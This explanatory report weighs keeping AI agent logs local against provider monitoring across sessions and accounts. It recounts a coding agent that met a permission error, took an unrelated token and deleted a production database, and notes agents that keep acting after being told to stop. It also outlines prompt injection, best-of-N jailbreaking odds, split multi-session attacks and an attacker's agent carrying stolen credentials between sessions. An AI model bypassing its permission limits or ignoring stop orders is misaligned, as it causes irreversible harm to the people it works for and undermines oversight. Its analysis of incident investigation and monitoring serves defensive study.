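# Keeping AI agent logs local or pooling them: privacy and the visibility of agent incidents

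## What agent logs contain and who can see them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools such as a browser, a code shell or a company database. While it works, the surrounding software can keep an activity log, which records the agent's inputs and outputs, its written reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. When an agent does damage, this log is usually the best evidence of how it happened. The log can also contain source code, customer records and passwords, so the organisations that run agents, known as deployers, often want to keep it on systems they control.

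Model providers (the companies that develop the underlying models and offer them to others), researchers and regulators instead want aggregate visibility, meaning the ability to see how often, where and how agents fail across many deployers. Deployers could keep the logs to themselves, model providers could monitor use across sessions and accounts, or deployers could report incidents to a public or shared body. How much a deployer would give up under each option depends on what the log contains and who can already read it.

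### A deleted database, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an engineer at a company that sells appointment software to clinics asks a coding agent to repair a failing database update in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing changes. The agent's command fails with a permission error. The agent then searches the project's files, finds an access token that a colleague of the engineer stored months ago for another job, and uses it to try to delete the staging database so that it can build a clean one. But the token also works on the live system, and the agent deletes the live database instead.

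A very similar incident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental companies. In a news report in the AI Incident Database, the founder, Jer Crane, says that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a "credential mismatch" in staging, found an unrelated token and used it to delete the production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, did not know that it could also delete storage. The last available backup was three months old. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), though the hosting company, Railway, later helped to resolve the incident.

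A full activity log of the invented case would hold roughly the following.

1. The system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every session) and the engineer's request. These reveal internal rules and who was working on what.
2. The files the agent opened, the command that failed and the error message. This is proprietary code, along with server names and the layout of the database, all of it useful to an attacker.
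3. The reasoning trace, the text the model produces while working out its next step. It might include a remark that the staging account lacks the necessary rights and that another credential might have them. A trace tends to repeat whatever the agent has just read, so it is as sensitive as everything before it.
4. The file search and the contents of the file with the token. From this point the log contains a working key to the live system, and anyone who can read the log can use the key until the company revokes it.
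5. The delete command and the reply confirming it. If the agent first looked at a few rows of the appointments table, patients' names are in the log too.
6. The closing message to the engineer. Metadata runs through the whole log: timestamps, session and user identifiers, the model version.

### Which records explain the deletion

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

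System factors are present before anyone gives the agent a task. They come from the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. For example, training may have rewarded the agent for finishing tasks and given too little weight to stopping at a barrier, or the scaffolding may have had no check that holds back destructive commands. To test such explanations, an investigator needs the system prompt, the scaffolding's logs and the change history of that model version, and in severe cases access to the model to rerun the session. The model provider holds much of this, so the clinic-software company could not finish this part of the inquiry alone.

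The contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had in the particular deployment. Here the token allowed far more than its job required, somebody had left it in a readable file, and the engineer's request may not have put the live system off limits. The relevant records are the request, the files and error messages the agent read, and details of the tools, such as what the token permitted and the state of the database before and after. Some of those details never enter the activity log, so the deployer or its hosting company has to add them.

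Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the damage. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, using these labels to describe observable behaviour without assuming a human-like mind. In the example, any of the four could have led to the deletion, and each would need a different fix. The agent may have overlooked a label marking the database as live, or processed the label and still treated the database as the test copy. It may have identified the database correctly and gone ahead anyway, or put the wrong identifier into an otherwise sensible command.

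To separate them, an investigator has little to go on except the reasoning trace and the sequence of actions. Ezell and colleagues map records to causes, and in their mapping those two and the metadata are the only parts of an activity log that bear on cognitive errors. Traces are imperfect evidence, because the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its action, but without them an investigator cannot get far. Ezell and colleagues tried their method on EchoLeak, a flaw that allowed a malicious email to extract confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. From public information they could conclude only that Copilot had either failed to tell the hidden commands from a user's request or recognised them and complied. The PocketOS incident is similarly hard to diagnose. The OECD's machine-written summary attributes it to a misinterpreted task, while Crane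 emphasises the agent's own initiative and the token's unexpected powers.

Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include redacted logs, the exact model version and a description of the tools. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs for a default period and give them to investigators on request. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that this fails where nobody stored the content.

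### What software records by default

Agent logs often lack the content of prompts and outputs, because common monitoring software leaves it out unless someone switches it on. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that programs emit about how they run. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still in development, covers calls to AI models and tools. Records that follow these conventions name the model and normally include token counts, the name of each tool and the type of any error. Prompts, outputs, tool arguments and tool results are all opt-in, with warnings that they may be sensitive. The conventions cite storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules. For sensitive production data, they recommend keeping the content in a separate store, with a reference to it in the main record.

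In the case of the deleted database, the default record would show a failed tool call, several successful ones (including the deletion), and a normal finish.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export telemetry to a collector that the customer runs, and its defaults are similar. Anthropic says that detailed tracing is off by default and that, once a customer turns it on, the traces still redact prompt text, tool inputs and tool content until the customer lifts each restriction. Even then, a tool call that raises an error produces no output event, so the traces could lack the text of the permission error that started the sequence. The engineer's own machine may have a fuller copy, since Anthropic says Claude Code stores session transcripts there in plain text for 30 days by default.

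GitLab, a software development platform, offers AI features that customers can run through their own gateway, the server that relays requests to the model. GitLab's *Logs for self-hosted models* explains that when an administrator of such a setup ticks "Collect usage data", prompts and responses are saved in log files on the company's own systems, and GitLab receives none of them. The ordinary request logs replace sensitive inputs with "FILTERED". If GitLab runs the gateway, ticking the same box sends usage data to GitLab but produces no detailed log there. The model provider's logs also lack the identifier that links a request across GitLab's components, which makes it harder to match the two sides' records of a session.

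### Who can read the record

The table shows who could see the deletion under five common arrangements. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's commitment not to store a customer's prompts and responses after processing them, subject to stated exceptions. An open-weight model is a model whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can run it where the developer can't see it. The entries for hosted models are based on Anthropic's *API and data retention* and, for the cloud company, AWS's *Data retention*, which covers Amazon's Bedrock service.

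| Arrangement | Model provider | Deployer | Another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-hosted model, with retention | The full exchange with the model, including the token and the delete command, for 30 days; up to 2 years if automated systems flag the session | Whatever its own software records | None by default |
| Provider-hosted model, with ZDR | Handles the exchange but stores no content afterwards, unless it flags the session or the law requires storage | Whatever its own software records | None by default |
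| Same model through a cloud company (Amazon Bedrock) | No content | Whatever its own software records | AWS: up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, with possible human review; nothing for models that permit zero retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Nothing | Everything, if content logging is on | None by default |
| Self-hosted monitor around a provider-hosted model | As in the first or second row, depending on the contract | Full content and alerts, if the monitor captures content | None, unless the monitor's vendor runs part of it |

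Even a provider that retains everything it receives has an incomplete record of what an agent did. A coding agent's shell typically runs in the customer's environment, so the provider receives the commands the model wrote and the text they returned, but cannot see the systems they affected. If an agent deleted a live database, the provider's copy would show a routine clean-up unless the returned text identified the database as live.

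Under ZDR, the provider keeps almost no record. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, but it uses them to enforce its usage policy, and the classifiers may not flag an engineer's honest request that ends in an accident. ZDR is also not a standard option for Anthropic's most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention for these by default, a rule that some customers dispute.

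Buying Claude through a cloud company can change which outside company holds a customer's logs, depending on the product. AWS processes the data on Bedrock, but Anthropic processes it on Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product.

The last two rows of the table both involve something "self-hosted", but they differ in what data goes to the model provider. In one, the deployer runs the model on its own machines, while in the other it runs only the monitor there, so every prompt, file and error message that the model needs still goes to the provider. Pierce, in *What “self-hosted” actually means in AI observability*, a guide from the monitoring vendor Arize AI, warns that vendors use the word for very different designs and advises buyers to ask separately where data is stored, where it is processed, who has administrative access and what crosses the network boundary. Arize sells self-hosted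 monitoring and has a commercial interest in buyers asking these questions, but the distinctions are sound, because a company can store every trace on its own servers and still send the text to an outside service for scoring.

In local-only monitoring, the strict version of keeping logs local, the activity log, the software that checks it and the resulting alerts all stay on systems the deployer controls. The model itself may run there or elsewhere. A newer arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls, while Anthropic's automated systems check them for misuse.

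### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

Broadly, an incident is an event in which an agent's use leads to harm or the agent breaks the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Reporting laws define incidents more narrowly, and official definitions differ over whether harm or broken limits should count.

The OECD's definition of an incident, which Ezell and colleagues use, requires harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines incidents by whether an agent broke its limits. The US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity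 agency (CISA) issued this voluntary guidance in October. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers. A "control incident" is a significant "uninstructed" action by an agent that undermines its operator's rules, technical limits or security measures, where these set the bounds of the task or let people oversee the agent. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it.

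Deleting the database was a control incident by this test, since the permission error marked a limit and nobody told the agent to get around it. It would probably still have been one if the live system had refused the command, because the agent would have bypassed a security measure by using the token, and the definition does not require outside damage. That second case is only a hazard under the OECD's wording. A control near-miss might be a session in which the agent finds the token and writes that it will try it, but the engineer stops it in time.

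Now suppose that one of the project's files contained a prompt injection, hidden text from an attacker ordering any agent that read it to delete the database. The command and the loss are the same as before, but the guidance classes the action as instructed, because "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. An injection therefore does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA compare the term with a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. An agent that carries out an attacker's order has a security problem, and fixing it starts with what the agent reads and whose instructions it accepts. The word "primary" seems to mean that an agent that goes well beyond what the attacker asked could still cause a control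 incident.

The two cases would look the same in a log of tool names and error types. To tell them apart, an investigator has to read the text the agent received before it acted.

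## The case for keeping agent logs with the deployer

Investigators often need text that the deployer has promised to keep private, so banks, hospitals and companies that serve law firms have strong reasons to keep agent logs under their own control. Supporters of keeping logs local also argue that pooled logs attract thieves and litigants, that outsiders can't tell what an agent had permission to do, and that central monitoring would let a few companies see everyone's work.

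### Duties of confidence

A law firm's agent may read privileged correspondence, and a bank's agent may read about an unannounced merger. Rules and contracts limit who can see such material, and they still apply when software copies it into a log. Zentera, which sells controls for self-hosted agents, makes the same point in *Evidence-Grade Audit Logging for Self-Hosted AI Agents*: "a log of prompts about customer accounts is customer data".

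Anthropic heard much the same from regulated customers while designing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps records in the customer's cloud storage. Many said that whoever reviews a flagged session has to be "one of their own", because their rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Storage was a separate obstacle, because a company that lets another firm hold its data may have to notify its own customers, amend contracts and satisfy internal audit rules. These requirements stalled buyers when Anthropic introduced 30-day retention, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

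Data-protection law adds a more general constraint. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation should collect no more personal data than its purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary, so a second copy of every session on an outside system needs its own justification. Logs also record when employees worked and what they asked the agent to do. In Germany, works councils have a legal say in introducing technology that can monitor staff. But these rights also apply against the employer, and keeping a transcript in-house does not help an engineer who worries about a manager reading it.

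Duties of confidence restrict who may read a log, but they rarely determine where the monitoring software must run. In the American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to OSTP Request on AI Policies for Health Care* (2025), the hospitals asked the US government to hold AI vendors that receive patient data to the same privacy and security standards as hospitals. They did not ask to stop sharing the data. Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, praised Anthropic's arrangement in similar terms: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

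Help Net Security notes that Anthropic's design partners were a self-selected group of large buyers, and an organisation that refuses all outside processing is unlikely to have joined. Still, the group included every US bank considered systemically important worldwide. If these banks can accept an outside company's software checking logs in their custody, confidentiality is a strong argument against letting the provider's staff read the logs, but a weaker one for strict local-only monitoring.

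### A pooled store as a target

Many deployers already send their agents' logs to an outside company that hosts tracing and debugging tools. TianPan.co's *The AI Observability Leak* (2026), an engineer's blog post, calls these services soft targets because their selling point is a searchable collection of full prompts, responses and tool calls. The services can also keep data longer than a deployer expects. LangSmith, one such service, keeps an ordinary trace for 14 days on its hosted plan, but keeps a trace with user feedback for 400 days. If a customer clicks "thumbs down" on a conversation about their mental health, LangSmith therefore stores it for more than a year longer.

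Attackers do target these suppliers. Braintrust, which evaluates and monitors AI applications, discovered on May 4, 2026 that attackers had broken into one of its AWS accounts. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, the account probably gave them access to the keys that customers use to call AI models. Braintrust asked all its customers to replace these keys. It confirmed that the breach had affected one customer and said that three more had seen suspicious spikes in usage, according to a company notice quoted in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026).

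Neither account reports any theft of logs, and OpenAI reported none in an earlier breach at Mixpanel, its web analytics supplier. In November 2025 an attacker exported a dataset that included names, email addresses and user identifiers but no prompts, responses or keys, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel. These two breaches show that a supplier with many AI customers can expose several of them at once, but they are not examples of a stolen log archive.

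In a letter citing government data, the American Hospital Association says that health care breaches affected 27 million people in 2020 and 259 million in 2024. It says most of the reported breaches came from attacks on organisations other than hospitals, including outside software suppliers, and that aggregating large datasets may itself create vulnerabilities. The association has an interest in blaming suppliers, since it opposes mandatory cybersecurity rules for hospitals in the same letter.

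But Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes two leaks of AI conversations, each from a single company's chat system. A researcher found 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from Sears Home Services in databases with no password. At the consulting firm McKinsey, an autonomous agent run by the security company CodeWall took less than two hours to reach 46.5 million plain-text messages on the firm's internal AI platform. It got in through SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. The agent could also have rewritten the system prompts that shape the advice McKinsey's consultants receive. McKinsey said it had no evidence that anyone else had reached client data.

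These cases cannot show which kind of store leaks more often. Keeping logs local limits how many organisations one breach can expose, but each deployer then has to protect its own store, and a small company may do that worse than a specialist. Customer-controlled storage gives the customer the same responsibility. In OpenAI's version, the customer holds up to 30 days of encrypted records, and Convective points out in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* that the buyer's own access controls and retention policies have to cover those records.

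### Logs in court

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a New York magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search the logs for evidence. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that Wang reasoned that even short-lived data can be critical once litigation begins, and that it was too early to weigh the burden against the benefit. OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and lost. It called the order an "overreach" that put its users' privacy at risk, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. The developer Willison (2025) noted that the order covered even private chats.

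On October 9, 2025, Wang approved an agreement between the two sides that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of September 26. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and to continue preserving the output of certain accounts.

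In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million anonymised logs. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but Wang found that it had not explained what the risk was, given the protective order in the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI had wanted to produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the full sample on January 5, 2026, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). In March, Wang ordered the production of another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

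Most of the people who wrote those chats had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A business that leaves its agent logs with a provider takes a similar risk, because a lawsuit it has no part in could suspend the deletion schedule in its contract. The parallel isn't exact, since the 20 million logs came from consumer accounts and businesses may have negotiated stronger terms.

Courts can also order a deployer to hand over logs it stores locally. The law firm Anderson Kill, in *OpenAI’s Discovery Dispute* (2025), warns that the ruling matters to any organisation that uses AI tools internally, because courts are starting to decide when litigants must produce AI-generated records. If clinics sued the appointment-software company over its deleted database, they would ask for the agent's log wherever it was stored. The company would at least know about the demand and could claim privilege or argue for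 a narrower search, which it might be unable to do in a case between its provider and a newspaper. The prospect of having to produce logs also gives a deployer a reason to record less, and then nobody can work out why the agent deleted the database.

### Who can judge an alert

Suppose a monitoring system flags the coding agent for picking up its colleague's token. Whether this is a serious breach depends on facts about the company, such as whether the team routinely shares that token or the colleague left it behind by mistake. The company's security staff can quickly ask the engineer, while an outsider sees only an agent using a valid credential.

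*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) offers some support for keeping logs with the deployer. It recommends automatic alerts for signs such as unusual sequences of tool calls, and regular samples for domain experts to inspect by hand, because many agent failures are visible in the step-by-step record but not in the final output. Zentera recommends that each record include both the policy in force and what the agent attempted, so that a reviewer can compare them. Under OpenAI's new safety system, customers receive the full alert and can investigate it with information from their own systems, while OpenAI's staff see only a category and a severity, according to the company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

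The deployer also has more ways to stop the agent. It can revoke the token, cut the network connection or kill the process, whereas a model provider can only refuse further requests or suspend the account. Many companies already have someone available to intervene. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 deployment teams. It found that 68% of production agents run for at most ten steps before a human has to intervene, and that 74% depend mainly on human evaluation.

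An agent can delete a database within ten steps, though, and the one at PocketOS took nine seconds. No reviewer at PocketOS or Anthropic would have read an alert in time. A check that holds back destructive commands before they run could have helped, and it has to sit between the agent and the deployer's systems. The need for speed is therefore a good argument for local controls, but it has little bearing on who should keep the log afterwards.

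It is also unclear how many deployers could act quickly. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related fields for its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). Of those polled, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting one down. Some of their colleagues may know, but that helps little if the respondents are the ones on duty when an incident happens.

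### How closely deployers watch their agents

Leaving logs with deployers only works if deployers read them. The best recent evidence on this comes from APRA (2026), Australia's financial regulator, which examined a selection of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. APRA found that the institutions monitored AI systems poorly after deployment. Few had continuous checks that would promptly reveal failures or broken controls, and APRA criticised the institutions' reliance on spot checks and samples. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess AI, particularly where agents were involved. Access management systems had not yet adjusted to agents either, and the same weakness let a forgotten token do so much damage in the invented case.

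These are wealthy, regulated institutions, so smaller deployers probably do worse. US hospitals give some idea of the gap. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 monitored it after deployment. But that figure comes from a survey by the US health department's technology office (ASTP, 2025), which found that fewer hospitals monitored all or most of their models. Predictive AI mostly produces risk scores and forecasts, which are easier to check than an agent's actions.

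The American Hospital Association says in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff for ongoing measurement, and that many of them have not deployed AI tools as a result. It wants vendors to be responsible for the continuing integrity of what they sell. That is hard to reconcile with keeping everything local, because a vendor cannot vouch for a tool whose behaviour it never sees. Customer-controlled monitoring doesn't solve the staffing problem, because somebody at the hospital still has to answer the alerts.

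For agents specifically, the figures come from *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Token Security, which sells agent-security software. Monitoring was largely periodic at 59% of organisations. Although 68% reported high confidence in their view of their agents, 82% had in the past year discovered agents they didn't know about. Token Security benefits from alarming numbers, but even if the true share that found unknown agents is half as large, many organisations have agents that nobody is monitoring.

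Deployers also have reasons not to look for incidents. A company that discovers an incident may have to explain it to customers, insurers or a regulator, and the record could help the other side in a lawsuit. If the company controls the only copy of the logs, it can delete or quietly edit anything embarrassing it finds.

### What secure logs and outside audits can fix

Editing is the easier problem to solve. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An administrator could still recompute the later hashes to hide the change, so the deployer can periodically send the latest hash to an outside party. That party learns nothing about the log's contents but can later show if someone has rewritten them.

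The agent must also be unable to reach the log. Zentera recommends storage that the agent cannot reach and that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A plain-text transcript on the engineer's machine would fail this test if the agent could edit the file through its shell.

Redacted logs are safer to keep for longer. Zentera suggests masking sensitive values and storing a keyed hash of each, which is a fingerprint that nobody can reproduce without a secret key. An ordinary hash of a patient's phone number would offer little protection, since an attacker could hash every possible number and look for a match. With keyed hashes, an investigator could still see that the agent later used the same token it had found, without reading the token itself. However, masking may also remove the instruction or label that explains the agent's behaviour.

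None of this restores an entry the software never wrote. Zentera concedes that traffic that bypasses the inspection point leaves no record, and that with a self-hosted model there is no vendor to ask for a second copy. A provider can also lose records, as OpenAI did in February 2026 with audit-log entries for events such as the creation and deletion of API keys. It could recover only part of the missing data (OpenAI, 2026). Storing logs only locally still has a real drawback, because two independent copies are safer than one.

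An outside auditor can look for gaps in the deployer's logs by comparing the company's list of agents with its bills from model providers, since even a provider that stores no prompts has to count usage to charge for it. A month of heavy usage with few logged sessions would need explaining. The auditor could also pick old alerts and ask what anyone did about them. However, APRA found little evidence at the institutions it examined that contracts with AI suppliers covered audit rights or incident notification, so an auditor might get only the deployer's records and not the supplier's. And unless the deployer agrees to publish the findings, other companies running the same agent learn nothing from them.

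### A view of everyone's work

The broadest argument for local logs is that pooling them could concentrate power. A company that could read the agent logs of most large banks, hospitals and software firms would know what many of them were planning, and so would a government that could compel that company to share what it knew. One company's access might extend widely, given that Anthropic discussed its safeguards with a quarter of the Fortune 100 as well as the big banks.

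Some customers also compete with their model provider. Cognition, for example, sells an autonomous software engineer that rivals Anthropic's Claude Code. In a statement included in Anthropic's announcement, Cognition stresses that "customer data and identities never leave our side".

In the ChatGPT litigation, an order to one company covered the conversations of a vast number of people who had no part in the case. A court or security agency could use a central store of agent logs in the same way. If deployers held their own logs, it would have to approach each of them separately, and each could object.

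There is much less evidence that model providers have abused their position. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. APRA found some institutions heavily dependent on a single AI provider, and few with tested plans for replacing one. Keeping logs local wouldn't solve that problem, because a bank that can't operate without one company's model depends on that company wherever it stores its logs.

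Designs that keep content from the provider's staff address much of the worry about surveillance, but the provider still has considerable control. Under OpenAI's system, the company can use an alert's category and severity to decide whether to act against a customer. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can appeal, and OpenAI says the customer may choose to share relevant information in support. In practice, the customer may have to hand over some of the material it was trying to keep private.

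## The case for letting the model provider monitor across sessions and accounts

Model providers argue that some misuse and agent misbehaviour looks harmless in each request and becomes visible only when many requests are compared. A provider can't make that comparison if it discards each request after checking it. In June 2026, Anthropic used this argument to justify requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced systems that compare requests without showing the content to the provider's staff.

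### What a single request can hide

The first example in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of N works is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.5%, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance that at least one of 500 works is about 92%. A reviewer who sees only one of those attempts can't tell from it that the other 499 were made.

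Still, a provider may not need to store content to catch this. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even under ZDR, so it could count how often one account triggers them. Hundreds of near-identical requests also tend to arrive close together, so a record covering only a few hours might be enough. Stored prompts help most when the classifier misses the variations and the model itself refuses them, because then no flag records the attempts.

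Attacks split between sessions are harder to catch. Suppose someone asks a coding agent on Monday to list the machines on a network, on Tuesday to write a script that tests logins, and on Thursday to compress a folder and upload it to a server. System administrators ask for all of these things. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* also notes that requests that each look like ordinary research may together reveal an attempted cyberattack.

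Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that each suspicious kind of request is five times as common among attackers as among everyone else. One such request raises the odds that an account is an attacker's to about 5 in 100,000. Four different kinds, if they are independent, raise them to 625 in 100,000, or 1 in 160. Seven kinds would bring the odds close to even. Real requests aren't independent, since an administrator who makes one of these kinds of request often makes the others, so the true odds would be lower. A provider would therefore need a fairly long record to notice a split attack, and many of its alerts would still be false alarms.

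Developers commonly send the whole conversation so far with every request to a model, so a single request can contain a long stretch of an agent's work. In the invented case of the deleted database, the permission error, the token and the delete command could all appear in the last request of the session. A classifier could in principle catch that sequence without any stored data. It would have much less evidence if the agent handed parts of the job to other agents, each with its own conversation, or saved something in one session and used it in another.

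Both happened in an operation that Anthropic documented in its September 2026 threat intelligence report. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the operation targeted roughly 50 organisations. The attacker's AI agent handed parts of the work to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This is good evidence for comparing the sessions of one attacker, but weaker evidence for storing the logs of ordinary businesses, because the organisations were targets and may not have used Claude. Pogorelec does not report how Anthropic found the operation or whether the attacker's account had ZDR.

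Stolen credentials are a better reason to monitor ordinary businesses. A thief who has a hospital's key sends valid requests that appear to come from a customer in good standing, and the main clue is that they differ from the hospital's usual traffic. An account that normally summarises insurance claims might start probing networks at night. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Volume alone can sometimes reveal a theft. After the breach at Braintrust, three customers noticed suspicious spikes in usage, which a provider could also see in its billing records. A thief who stayed within the normal volume would be much harder to detect from those records.

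Some risks arise without an attacker, such as OpenAI's example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. One conversation may be enough to reveal this behavior, but not to show whether it keeps happening. When a coding agent uses a colleague's token once, the cause may be something odd about that project. But if the same model does it in forty sessions at different companies in the week after an update, the update is a likely cause, and the provider can fix it for everyone. The ability to find such patterns is the best argument for having the provider monitor for agent incidents, as opposed to attacks.

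### From a 30-day rule to customer-held data

Anthropic's rule took effect on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos is available only to approved partners. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Organisations with ZDR had to turn on retention to use the new models, but they could do so in a separate workspace and keep ZDR elsewhere.

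Anthropic also let its staff open a conversation only if a system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers examined these conversations with tools that prevented copying and export, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. These controls addressed casual snooping, but they did not help a bank or law firm whose rules barred all outside reviewers.

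The rule caused particular trouble on Amazon Bedrock. AWS had not shared customers' data with the developers of earlier models, and some customers had chosen Bedrock for that reason. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), anyone who wanted the new models had to accept a setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic. But Anthropic had told Bedrock customers on its help page, apparently before the launch, that retained data would stay in their AWS environment.

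Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that AWS had given up its value as a neutral intermediary between companies and model providers. He also warned European organisations that the retained data would be subject to US legal requests. A German practitioner on Reddit called the rule a "deal breaker". Another commenter, who handled health data, asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that US law requires before a company shares patient records. AWS had given security teams no advance notice of the setting.

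Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models for all users. It cited a US export control directive, so the withdrawal was not a response to the complaints. Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock. InfoQ's evidence of customer resistance is one researcher's critique and a few Reddit comments, but Anthropic later acknowledged that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, had "found it difficult to use models with data retention".

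On August 19, OpenAI said it would keep offering ZDR for its frontier models and previewed Private Safety Processing, a zero-retention safety system. It said some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content. OpenAI did not name Anthropic, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies' approaches. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned a wider rollout and a technical white paper for September.

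OpenAI nevertheless accepted Anthropic's main premise. It said that its existing ZDR-compatible checks evaluated each interaction individually, and that some serious risks might be visible only across several interactions. Its agreement is some evidence for the premise, because OpenAI could have sold ZDR more easily by denying that there was a problem.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, alongside Claude Fable 5.1. The Stack reported that customers would still have to store data that Anthropic's systems could monitor, but could keep it in their own cloud accounts. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for internal business applications. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still applied to this traffic, and Anthropic could change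 or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

This temporary arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument in June that serious misuse is often visible only across many requests. For some months, Anthropic let eligible customers use its most capable generally available models without the monitoring it had called necessary. Perhaps it considered large, identifiable companies a low risk, or feared losing them to OpenAI.

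The public beta of EFS opened in November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else, and Anthropic applied it to Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Customers that adopt EFS must still keep their data where monitoring software can read it.

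### What happens to a conversation

Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, the US banks' risk centre, helped Anthropic define the requirements. Help Net Security quotes the centre's head, Scott DePasquale, as saying that they worked out who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a human may look. The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers. The OpenAI entries reflect its August preview.

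| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | The customer's Amazon S3 or Google Cloud storage | Infrastructure the customer controls; OpenAI was also developing an option on its own servers |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer, including for content on OpenAI's servers |
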